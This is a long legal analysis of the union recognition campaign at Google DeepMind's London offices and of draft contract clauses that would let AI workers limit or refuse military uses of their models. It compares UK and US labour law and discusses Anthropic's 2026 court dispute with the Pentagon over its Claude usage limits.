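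The two unions had already campaigned across Google's UK workforce over more ordinary workplace issues. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganisations, pay, and the handling of performance reviews and grievances. *CAC Outcome* (2025), from the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes, concerns an earlier application by the same unions about Google UK, which is separate from the DeepMind case.

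DeepMind's managers rejected the request on 19 May, the last of the ten working days the unions had given them to respond. They offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. The offer started a 20-working-day negotiation period, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). Without an extension, that period would have ended in mid-June.

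The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to its personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, said the company had acted in good faith from the start.

In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who had taken part in the union campaign, resigned in public. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over Google's current military contracts. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several workers about the military use of Google's AI, some of whom had recently resigned. Liguori published her employment contract, which forbade her to disparage DeepMind for the rest of her life. Steinhorn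 reports that the company now wants to amend such clauses in existing contracts. If it does, the staff will have won a change to their terms through bad publicity, before any union had the right to negotiate for them.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee.

### How the recognition procedure works

The procedure dates from 1999 and is in Schedule A1 of the 1992 Act. A union first asks the employer, which must have more than 20 workers, for recognition. If the employer refuses, or talks fail, the union applies to the committee. A panel then decides, in turn, whether to accept the application, which workers the union would negotiate for (the bargaining unit), and whether those workers want the union to represent them. If most of them already belong to the union, the panel can normally declare recognition without a vote. Otherwise it holds a ballot.

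The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed two obstacles to union recognition. A union no longer has to show at the outset that most of the bargaining unit would probably favour recognition. It needs only to show that 10 per cent of the unit are members, a figure that ministers may lower. To win the ballot it now needs only a majority of the votes, whereas before it also needed the support of at least 40 per cent of the unit. In a unit of 1,200 people, the unions would need 120 members to get started. Under the old rule they would have needed at least 480 votes to win the ballot, but now 200 would be enough if 150 people voted against.

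The committee checks support without telling the employer who has signed up. The two unions promised this to people who signed Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which asks for each signatory's name and job title. The promise is important because several organisers at the company will speak to reporters only anonymously.

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon, but it will probably take place in 2027. The committee does not seem to have announced that it has accepted the application. After acceptance, the parties normally get 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit, and they may well disagree. WIRED reported that the application covered about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts the London staff at 1,200.

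Another case from the CWU's technology branch gives an idea of the timing. Wikimedia's UK staff and their employer could not agree on whether the bargaining unit should include managers, so the Central Arbitration Committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A ballot can go ahead only after such a decision. The committee's caseload has also grown, from 77 cases of all kinds in 2024-25 to 98 in 2025-26, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2025-26*.

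The size of the bargaining unit could decide the result. If Google persuaded the panel that the unit should cover all its UK staff, DeepMind's organisers would have to win over thousands of salespeople and engineers who may care little about the Pentagon. But the panel must start from the unit the unions propose, and may reject it only if it is inappropriate, chiefly because it is incompatible with effective management. DeepMind has its own leadership and offices, which helps the unions.

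### What recognition would make Google discuss

According to Steinhorn's sources, management argues that staff may negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Management is right about what the statutory procedure can force on Google, because Schedule A1 defines collective bargaining as negotiation over those three subjects unless the parties agree on others. The unions know this, because their earlier petition at Google UK asked for bargaining over those subjects. Google also told AFP, in the report that Morningstar carried, that it had declined a request to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday".

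The three subjects cover slightly more than their names suggest. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute between the airline Jet2 and its pilots' union, which had won recognition through the committee. The court held that Jet2 had to negotiate over rostering proposals even though they would not become part of the pilots' contracts, because rosters relate to hours. By the same reasoning, DeepMind's unions could insist on discussing a rule that nobody loses salary or bonus for declining a military project, because such a rule relates to pay. But the choice of customer does not relate to hours, so they could not insist on discussing it on that ground.

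Even on these subjects, Google would have to negotiate but would not have to agree. If the two sides cannot settle how to negotiate, the committee sets a method, usually a yearly cycle of written claims and meetings. The method has the force of a contract, and a court can order the employer to follow it. A British union that wins recognition this way therefore has an enforceable right to meetings, but any agreement reached in them is normally unenforceable.

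Management's argument is wrong if it means that staff have no lawful way to press for anything else. In Britain, a union can lawfully organise a strike without being recognised. The CWU could ballot its members at DeepMind now, and the definition of a trade dispute in section 244 covers duties and discipline as well as pay. It also covers recognition, so a strike to make Google recognise the unions could be lawful. If Google refused to discuss a right to decline projects because recognition did not cover it, the refusal would help the union show that a dispute existed.

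### What a voluntary agreement could add

Google can still recognise the unions by agreement, and the two sides could then negotiate over any subject they chose. Besides the four sample clauses, they could agree on who sits on an ethics body, how early the company must disclose a contract, and what happens to people who move off a project. Because the unions have already made a formal request, Google could not end the recognition agreement for three years without their consent. If an individual promise had its own expiry date within that period, Google could refuse to renew it.

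The unions would also need a sentence in the agreement making its terms legally binding. Google would probably resist this for the customer clause but might accept it for the refusal clause, which would burden the company less.

Recognition also entitles a union to information it needs for bargaining, but the 1992 Act lets an employer withhold anything that it received in confidence or whose disclosure would harm national security. Details of work on a classified network would fall under both exceptions.

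The unions have some leverage to get more than the minimum. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid off staff for years and worries about losing them, because trained researchers are scarce and the technology changes too quickly for newcomers to catch up. Liguori told her that companies could not risk a strike by the people who maintain Gemini. The engineers at East Kilbride had the same kind of advantage, and they could also hold back the engines in their plant. At Google, AI researchers in other countries could continue work on the same model.

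### Banning named armies or autonomous weapons

British law would let Google sign the customer clause and the application clause, but a strike for either would probably be unprotected. The CWU's demand to end use by Israel and the US military is a customer clause, and the choice of customers is not on the list in section 244. The demand to restore the 2018 pledge is an application clause, and it fails for much the same reason. Google could also argue, as the London hospital trust did in 1998, that the dispute is about a commercial contract.

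An application clause would also conflict with the Pentagon agreement. If Google has promised the Pentagon use for "any lawful purpose", it cannot promise its staff to exclude autonomous weapons without renegotiating that agreement. A union that called an unprotected strike to force the change might be sued for inducing Google to break its contract with the Pentagon, and for inducing its own members to break their employment contracts. British law limits damages in such claims to £1 million for the largest unions, far less than the American dockworkers had to pay over Soviet wood. An injunction is the greater danger, because it would stop the strike before it put any pressure on Google.

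Both clauses become harder to win if a different Google company holds the military contract. Google sells to American agencies largely through a US subsidiary, Google Public Sector, but the unions sent their request to Google UK. As in the Dimbleby case, a British court would treat these as separate companies, and Google UK could truthfully say that it has no power to cancel the contract. If Google UK held the contract, for example with the Ministry of Defence, the unions would avoid this problem but would still have to show that a sale is an employment matter.

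If Google signed anyway and said that the clause was binding, the union could seek an injunction against the sale, since English judges usually hold a party to an express promise not to do something. Damages would be almost nothing, because the union loses no money when Google sells to an army, so it would need the injunction. But a judge would hesitate to interfere with a contract affecting an ally's defence. A promise by the British company also does not bind its American sister company, so the union would want Alphabet to sign too. Alphabet's promise might fall outside the rules on collective agreements because Alphabet isn't the employer. The safest form would therefore be a deed, which is binding in English law even if the union gives nothing in return.

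A classified network makes the application clause even harder to enforce. A court cannot enforce a ban on weapons that select targets without human approval if nobody is allowed to tell it how the weapons work.

The unions could narrow the application clause to the workplace: "The company will not assign work on autonomous weapons to anyone in its London offices." The clause concerns how the employer allocates work, which is on the section 244 list, and the British company controls that allocation whoever holds the contract. A strike for the clause would have a fair chance of protection. But Google could send the work to California, although it would lose the help of the London specialists.

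### A right to refuse projects

The refusal clause is the strongest of the four in Britain. It matches the clause that Lord Denning suggested in the BBC case, and under the Lords' ruling on the disruptive pupil, a dispute over what workers must do is a trade dispute. The clause also avoids the problem of separate companies, because an engineer who refuses a London manager's order to adapt Gemini for the Pentagon is in dispute with the British employer, whichever Google company the Pentagon pays.

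The unions' publicity could still hurt them, as the telephone engineers' letters did in the *Mercury* case. Google's lawyers would quote the CWU's statement about ending use by Israel and the US military, and argue that the refusal clause was a pretext. The unions could answer that they had asked for a right to refuse since the campaign began. They would be safest if they balloted on that demand alone.

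The sample clause would work less well at DeepMind than at an arms factory, because most of DeepMind's researchers improve a general model that the Pentagon uses along with everybody else. Somebody who makes Gemini better at reasoning is not working on "a project for the customer", so the clause would protect few people besides the engineers who adapt or support the classified version. If the unions widened it to cover any work that might help an army, researchers could refuse most of what they do, and Google would be very unlikely to agree. DeepMind's staff would need a line like the one the Indiana foundry worker drew between steel and turrets. They could perhaps draw it at training a model on military data or testing it for a military customer.

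The right to refuse is easier to enforce than the other clauses, because an engineer could probably sue on it as a term of the employment contract. A court might also block a dismissal before it happened. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court stopped Tesco from dismissing warehouse workers to take away a pay supplement that it had negotiated with their union and promised them permanently. The judges decided that the promise would mean little if Tesco could end it by dismissing the workers. An engineer could make the same argument about a right to refuse, especially if the clause called it permanent.

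Some staff may already have limited protection. British discrimination law covers philosophical as well as religious beliefs, and judges have named pacifism as an example. An employer that requires a pacifist to work on weapons may have to show that the requirement is a proportionate way of meeting a legitimate business need. But a person who accepts some wars and objects to one government's conduct may not qualify, and DeepMind could often show that it needs the work done. From January 2027 employees will also be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years. DeepMind would have to justify the dismissal in such a claim, but a tribunal may well accept refusal of a reasonable instruction as a good reason. A refusal clause would establish in advance that an instruction to do the work it covers is unreasonable.

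### Consultation and an ethics body

Section 244 protects strikes for talks about employment matters but not about sales, so the unions would do best to ask for talks about who will work on a military contract. Management could not hold those talks without revealing that the contract exists.

If an American company signs the contract, the British employer may learn of it late or not at all. A clause requiring discussion "before signing a contract" would not apply, because the British company signs nothing. The unions could instead require discussion before the British company assigns London staff to work for any military customer of the group.

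Staff could get something similar without a union. Regulations from 2004 require an employer with at least 50 employees to negotiate an arrangement for informing and consulting them if 2 per cent of them ask. If negotiations fail, standard terms apply, and the employer must tell staff how its activities are likely to develop, which could include a large military programme. The employer can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business. The maximum penalty for ignoring the rules is £75,000, and staff cannot use the rules to reverse a decision. Google's UK staff already seem to have a forum, and if it rests on a formal agreement, they would need much wider support to replace it.

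If Google made a consultation clause binding and then ignored it, a court could order the company to hold the talks. The order would be of some use before a contract began, but very little afterwards.

The power of the independent ethics body would depend on who appoints its members and whether Google must follow its rulings. Google announced an earlier outside panel in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after staff protested against one of the members. The protest arguably succeeded, but it also showed how easily Google could close such a body. If a binding collective agreement established the new body, Google would need the unions' consent to abolish it during the agreement. However, a strike to obtain the body would probably not be protected, because the body would deal with products and customers.

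### The threatened research strikes

The CWU says the campaign could include "research strikes", in which employees would stay at work but refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. British law treats this as industrial action short of a strike. Staff who refuse part of their duties break their contracts, so a union that calls for such action needs a trade dispute, a ballot that asks about this kind of action, and ten days' notice to the employer. A research strike to win union recognition or a right to refuse could meet the trade dispute requirement, but one meant to make Google cancel the Pentagon agreement almost certainly would not.

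A partial refusal may also cost staff as much pay as a full strike. In the 1980s housing officers in the London borough of Tower Hamlets did all their normal work except answering councillors' enquiries. The council had warned that it would not accept partial work, and it paid them nothing for about five weeks. The Court of Appeal upheld this, even though one officer needed only about three hours to deal with the backlog afterwards. Google could give its researchers the same warning, and a researcher who then spent a month on protein biology instead of Gemini would risk losing that month's salary.

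If union members take part in industrial action that their union has not authorised, the action is unofficial, and anyone dismissed while taking part normally cannot claim unfair dismissal. After a valid ballot over a trade dispute, the law treats dismissal for taking part as unfair. Researchers who want to protest over Gemini are therefore much safer if they wait for the ballot, but the ballot is lawful only if the union can describe the dispute as one about their work.

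### Google's position and the staff who disagree

Google says it respects each employee's right to make an informed decision about a union, and that it has listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, managers first argued that unions were undemocratic and later made the legal argument about pay, hours and holidays. The employees thought management had been "timid" in opposing the campaign since Liguori's resignation.

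Staff who oppose the union have said little in public, so their reasons must largely be inferred. Some presumably agree with Hassabis and Manyika that democracies need good AI for their defence. They could point out that if Google withdrew, the Pentagon would still have its agreements with other companies, and Google would lose any influence over how the Pentagon uses the technology. Others may want to negotiate their own pay, or may object to paying for a campaign about Gaza through union subscriptions.

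They also have a fair complaint about the new ballot rules. On a low turnout, a few hundred people could choose a union to represent 1,200, and the terms it negotiates could become part of everyone's contracts, including those of people who voted against it. The organisers seem to recognise this danger, since they hope more than half the staff will vote. Supporters of the new rules would answer that the old threshold counted everyone who did not vote as a vote against.

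Google employees who want a union but support defence work now have another choice. The 2025 Act gave unions a right of access to workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let Prospect recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross in London. Prospect spoke up for defence workers at the TUC. If it gained many members at DeepMind, the CWU and Unite would find it harder to present a ban on military customers as the wish of the whole staff. Both camps could more easily support a right to refuse.

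## Sample end-use clauses for an American AI company

American AI workers have protested against their employers' customers since 2018 without a recognised union to bargain for them. They have won some changes, but dozens have lost their jobs.

### What protest has won and cost

The 2018 petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage programme, was the most successful. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes the letter, in which more than 3,000 Google employees asked the chief executive to cancel the project and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Google let the contract run out in 2019 and does not seem to have dismissed anyone for signing.

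In 2024 Google responded differently to a protest over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and, according to the campaigners, about 50 in total. The workers filed charges with the NLRB, alleging that Google had punished them for protected activity and that some of those dismissed had only been watching. Google replied that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices. The Board does not seem to have ruled on the charges.

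Microsoft staff objected to the company's work for the Israeli military. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations, and within days neither worked there. In May Microsoft dismissed an engineer who had interrupted the chief executive's conference speech. In August it dismissed four more people after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

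That month the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft had written the limit itself, and enforced it only after journalists found the breach. The protests probably made the report harder to ignore, but nobody can say how much they contributed.

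Quieter methods have not always worked better. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement from inside the company. Turner drafted limits for government AI contracts, had legal experts review them and lobbied senior colleagues. Google signed the agreement without evaluating the draft, and Turner left.

### When the law protects a protest about a product

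Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act lets employees act together for their "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. Section 7 is harder to apply to a protest about a product, because the product mostly affects people outside the company.

The leading case on how far section 7 extends is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter on their own time in nonworking areas of the plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose an anti-union provision in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company refused permission because it had no control over either issue. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the workers, holding that employees may try to improve their position through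 politics as well as through their employer. But the Court added that some causes are "so attenuated" from employees' interests that section 7 does not cover them.

Employees who petition that nobody should have to build targeting software have a good claim to protection under *Eastex*, because the petition is about their own duties. They have a weaker claim if they petition the company to stop selling to an army, though they could argue that military work changes their jobs and that their employer, unlike the one in *Eastex*, controls the decision they object to. In 2021 the NLRB's acting General Counsel sided with several workers Google had fired in 2019 after they campaigned against its work for the US border agency. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether section 7 protects a campaign against a customer.

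Workers who publicly criticise the product also risk dismissal. During a pay dispute in 1949, technicians at a television station in North Carolina handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes and did not mention the dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. An engineer who publicly calls the company's model dangerous is safer if the statement explains how the danger relates to employees' working conditions.

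Employees can also lose their protection because of how they protest, whatever the cause. The Supreme Court decided in 1939 that an employer may dismiss workers who occupy its premises, which makes the Google and Microsoft sit-ins hard to defend. The NLRB generally does not protect people who stay at work, collect their pay and repeatedly refuse part of the job. Engineers who jointly refuse to work on a military project but continue with everything else could lose protection under that rule.

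A refusal clause would remove much of this risk. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck that he believed had faulty brakes, and his collective agreement allowed drivers to refuse unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that an employee who honestly and reasonably relies on a right in a collective agreement is acting together with colleagues, even when alone. An engineer who relied on a refusal clause could therefore claim section 7 protection, which is usually unavailable to a lone objector without such a clause.

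### Staff outside the Act

The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or reward other workers, or to assign or direct their work. In 2006 the NLRB classified some of a hospital's charge nurses as supervisors because they decided which nurse took which patient. A research lead who regularly decides who runs which experiments may be a supervisor by the same reasoning. An engineer who only passes on a manager's instructions is still covered, whatever their job title.

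Courts also exclude managers who make company policy, although the Act does not mention them. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court decided that a private university's professors were managers because they effectively controlled its courses, grading and admissions. If an ethics committee of researchers could decide which contracts a company accepts, the company might argue that its members were managers and could not belong to the bargaining unit. Members of a committee that only gives advice are much less likely to be excluded.

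The people with the most influence may therefore have the least protection. Turner recounts that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. A chief scientist is almost certainly a manager, and Google could fire a manager for a protest that section 7 would protect if a junior engineer made it.

### The customer clause

The promise not to supply a named country's armed forces is the least likely of the four sample clauses to be upheld. Its defenders could argue that a foreign army is not a "person" under section 8(e), the hot cargo ban, and that the clause has nothing to do with any other firm's labour relations. An excluded contractor could cite *Allied* and *National Woodwork* and has the better argument. However, no court has ruled on a clause like this.

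Anybody may file a charge with the NLRB, so the clause could be challenged even if the company supported it. The clause is almost certainly a permissive subject of bargaining after *First National Maintenance*, so the union could not strike for it. Antitrust law is a smaller risk if only one company signs. If the clause is lawful, an arbitrator could order the company to stop deliveries, and courts normally enforce awards based on the agreement. If section 8(e) makes the clause void, the union could break the law just by demanding arbitration.

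A union could pursue part of the same aim through pay:

"An employee who resigns within 90 days after the company first supplies [the named armed forces] will receive the severance pay due to an employee whom the company lays off."

The company may still sell to anyone, severance pay is ordinarily a mandatory subject, and an arbitrator can easily calculate what the company owes. The sum must stay modest, because if it were large enough to make the sale pointless, the NLRB might treat it like the royalties on non-union cargo.

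Section 8(e) covers only agreements between an employer and a labour organisation. A company that wants to bind itself could make the original promise in each employee's contract, without a union. But the Act defines a labour organisation broadly, so a staff group that negotiated the promise might count as one. An employee who sued over a breach would also struggle to show a financial loss.

### The application clause

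An application clause barring the model's use in weapons that choose their targets without human approval is easier to defend, because the company could still sell to every customer and the footnote in *National Woodwork* leaves some room for objections to a product itself. But a weapons maker may want the model only for such weapons, and no court has decided whether limiting how a customer uses a product counts as ceasing to do business with that customer.

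The clause is probably a permissive subject, and its antitrust defence is strongest if each military version needs special engineering.

If the company signed the clause and then promised an army unrestricted use, it could not use one contract as an excuse for breaking the other. In *W. R. Grace v. Rubber Workers* (1983), a company settled a discrimination complaint with a government agency on terms that conflicted with the seniority rules in its collective agreement. An arbitrator awarded back pay to workers whose seniority rights were violated, and the Supreme Court upheld the award because the company had voluntarily made two incompatible promises. But courts will not enforce an award that violates an explicit public policy, and the government would surely argue that an order to stop supplying the US military violates one.

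The union would do better with a clause about testing, if its members already test the company's models:

"Before the company supplies a model for use in a weapon, employees in the bargaining unit will test it for that use. No employee will have to sign a safety approval that the results do not support."

The first sentence keeps existing work for existing staff, which *National Woodwork* allows. The second covers what the employer can order an employee to do, so it is probably a mandatory subject of bargaining. An arbitrator could check whether the tests took place without knowing how the army used the model afterwards. The drawback for the union is that a manager could still read a bad result and approve the sale.

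### The refusal clause

The refusal clause has the best chance of the four in the United States, but its present wording is a weakness because it lets employees decline work for "the customer or the use named above". Naming a customer could be compared to the dairies' unlawful promise to the Teamsters. A clause that names only a kind of work looks more like the right to refuse to drive a truck with bad brakes.

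An employer that wanted to avoid bargaining over the clause would argue that faulty brakes endanger the driver, but writing targeting software does not endanger the engineer. The union could reply that assignments and discipline are mandatory subjects of bargaining whatever the employee's reason for objecting. Congress has also treated conscience as a workplace matter. Since 1973, federal law has protected staff at many publicly funded hospitals who refuse to take part in abortions. No court has applied this reasoning to weapons work, but the union has the better case because the clause decides only who does the work. The clause should also pose little antitrust risk, since it does not restrict whom the company supplies.

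A safer version would leave out the customer and give the employee reasons to refuse that any employer would recognise:

"An employee may decline an assignment to build, test or support a system designed to select or attack human targets. Nobody will have to accept such an assignment without training in the relevant law and a written promise that the company will pay any resulting legal costs. The company will offer an employee who declines other available work at the same pay, and may give the assignment to anyone willing."

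If a judge rejected the conscience-based right, the union could still enforce the provisions on training and protection against legal costs, because those are ordinary benefits. An arbitrator could reinstate a dismissed engineer with back pay, which is a familiar remedy.

### The consultation clause

After *Heartland*, the consultation clause is unlikely to count as a hot cargo clause, and it poses hardly any antitrust risk. The doubt is whether the company must bargain over it. The union should therefore ask for talks about the effects on employees, which the company cannot refuse:

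"At least 30 days before assigning employees to work for a military customer, the company will tell the union how many people it needs and what vetting the work requires, and will bargain over the effects on those employees."

An arbitrator could order the company to hold the talks and perhaps to delay the assignments. For classified work, the parties could agree to brief a union representative with a security clearance.

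A company might prefer to set up its own staff council, but the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to create or control a labour organisation. In *Electromation* (1992), the NLRB applied that rule to committees a manufacturer had set up to discuss matters such as pay and absenteeism. A company-run council could lawfully discuss which armies to supply, but it might become illegal if it began negotiating over who has to do that work.

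### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. The limits were company policy, not terms agreed with a union, but the dispute shows what a company can lose over such a clause.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military work always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block a forbidden use.

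In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

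On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work, which Lin's order calls a "secondary boycott". In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

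The courts have disagreed, partly because the two laws differ. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She also blocked Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that Pentagon officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.

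On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under a 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority thought that the law did not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. It rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over the company's views on regulation.

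Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts. According to CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, she warned that the majority's reading covers any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Her reading fits the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", better than the majority's. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so.

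### What a union clause would have changed

An enforceable application clause would have bound Anthropic to the two limits it kept anyway. The clause would have mattered more for the restrictions Anthropic gave up during the talks, because the company would have needed the union's consent to drop any that the agreement covered.

Such a clause would not have stopped the Pentagon. The appeals court held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company that refused because of a promise to its staff would be in the same position. Its free speech claim might be weaker, because Lin's ruling depends on the government having retaliated against public criticism, and a company that quietly cited its collective agreement would have voiced less of it.

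The clause also would not have protected Anthropic from the Defense Production Act. The Act shields companies from damages for complying with an order under it, so a union could not have claimed compensation if the government had forced Anthropic to drop the limits. Whether the government could lawfully have used the Act this way is unsettled, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to do so.

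The union would also have found breaches hard to prove, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A company that loses billions may also cut union members' jobs or pay, and would press the union to give up the clause. The union could prepare for this by getting the company to agree in advance that a government sanction reopens talks on the clause but doesn't cancel it.

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported their rival Anthropic's limits without any contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic that they signed in a personal capacity.

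### Who should decide on military uses

The government's main argument against Anthropic applies equally to unions. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, says in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters cannot remove a company's board or a union's bargaining committee, as they can a president. An application clause could let a few hundred engineers decide what equipment soldiers have, although the soldiers bear the risk if it fails.

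This argument also has a practical version. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects to a supplier selling a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses. Katsas likewise worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

The reply is that declining to supply something is different from commanding an army. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which its makers are well placed to judge, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose one. If no supplier will agree, Congress can compel them by law, and voters can judge that decision. "All lawful uses" also includes uses Congress has not yet considered, so it leaves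 many decisions to the president alone.

This reply is convincing while several companies sell similar models. It is less convincing if only one or two can do the job, because their refusal may then determine whether the army gets a model at all. The democratic argument is also much weaker against a refusal clause, since the army still gets its system as long as somebody is willing to build it. Even in wartime, American law has excused sincere pacifists from combat.

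A union could answer the practical objection, that a military unit might lose a system during an operation, by limiting its clause to new contracts and requiring a transition period before any existing service ends.
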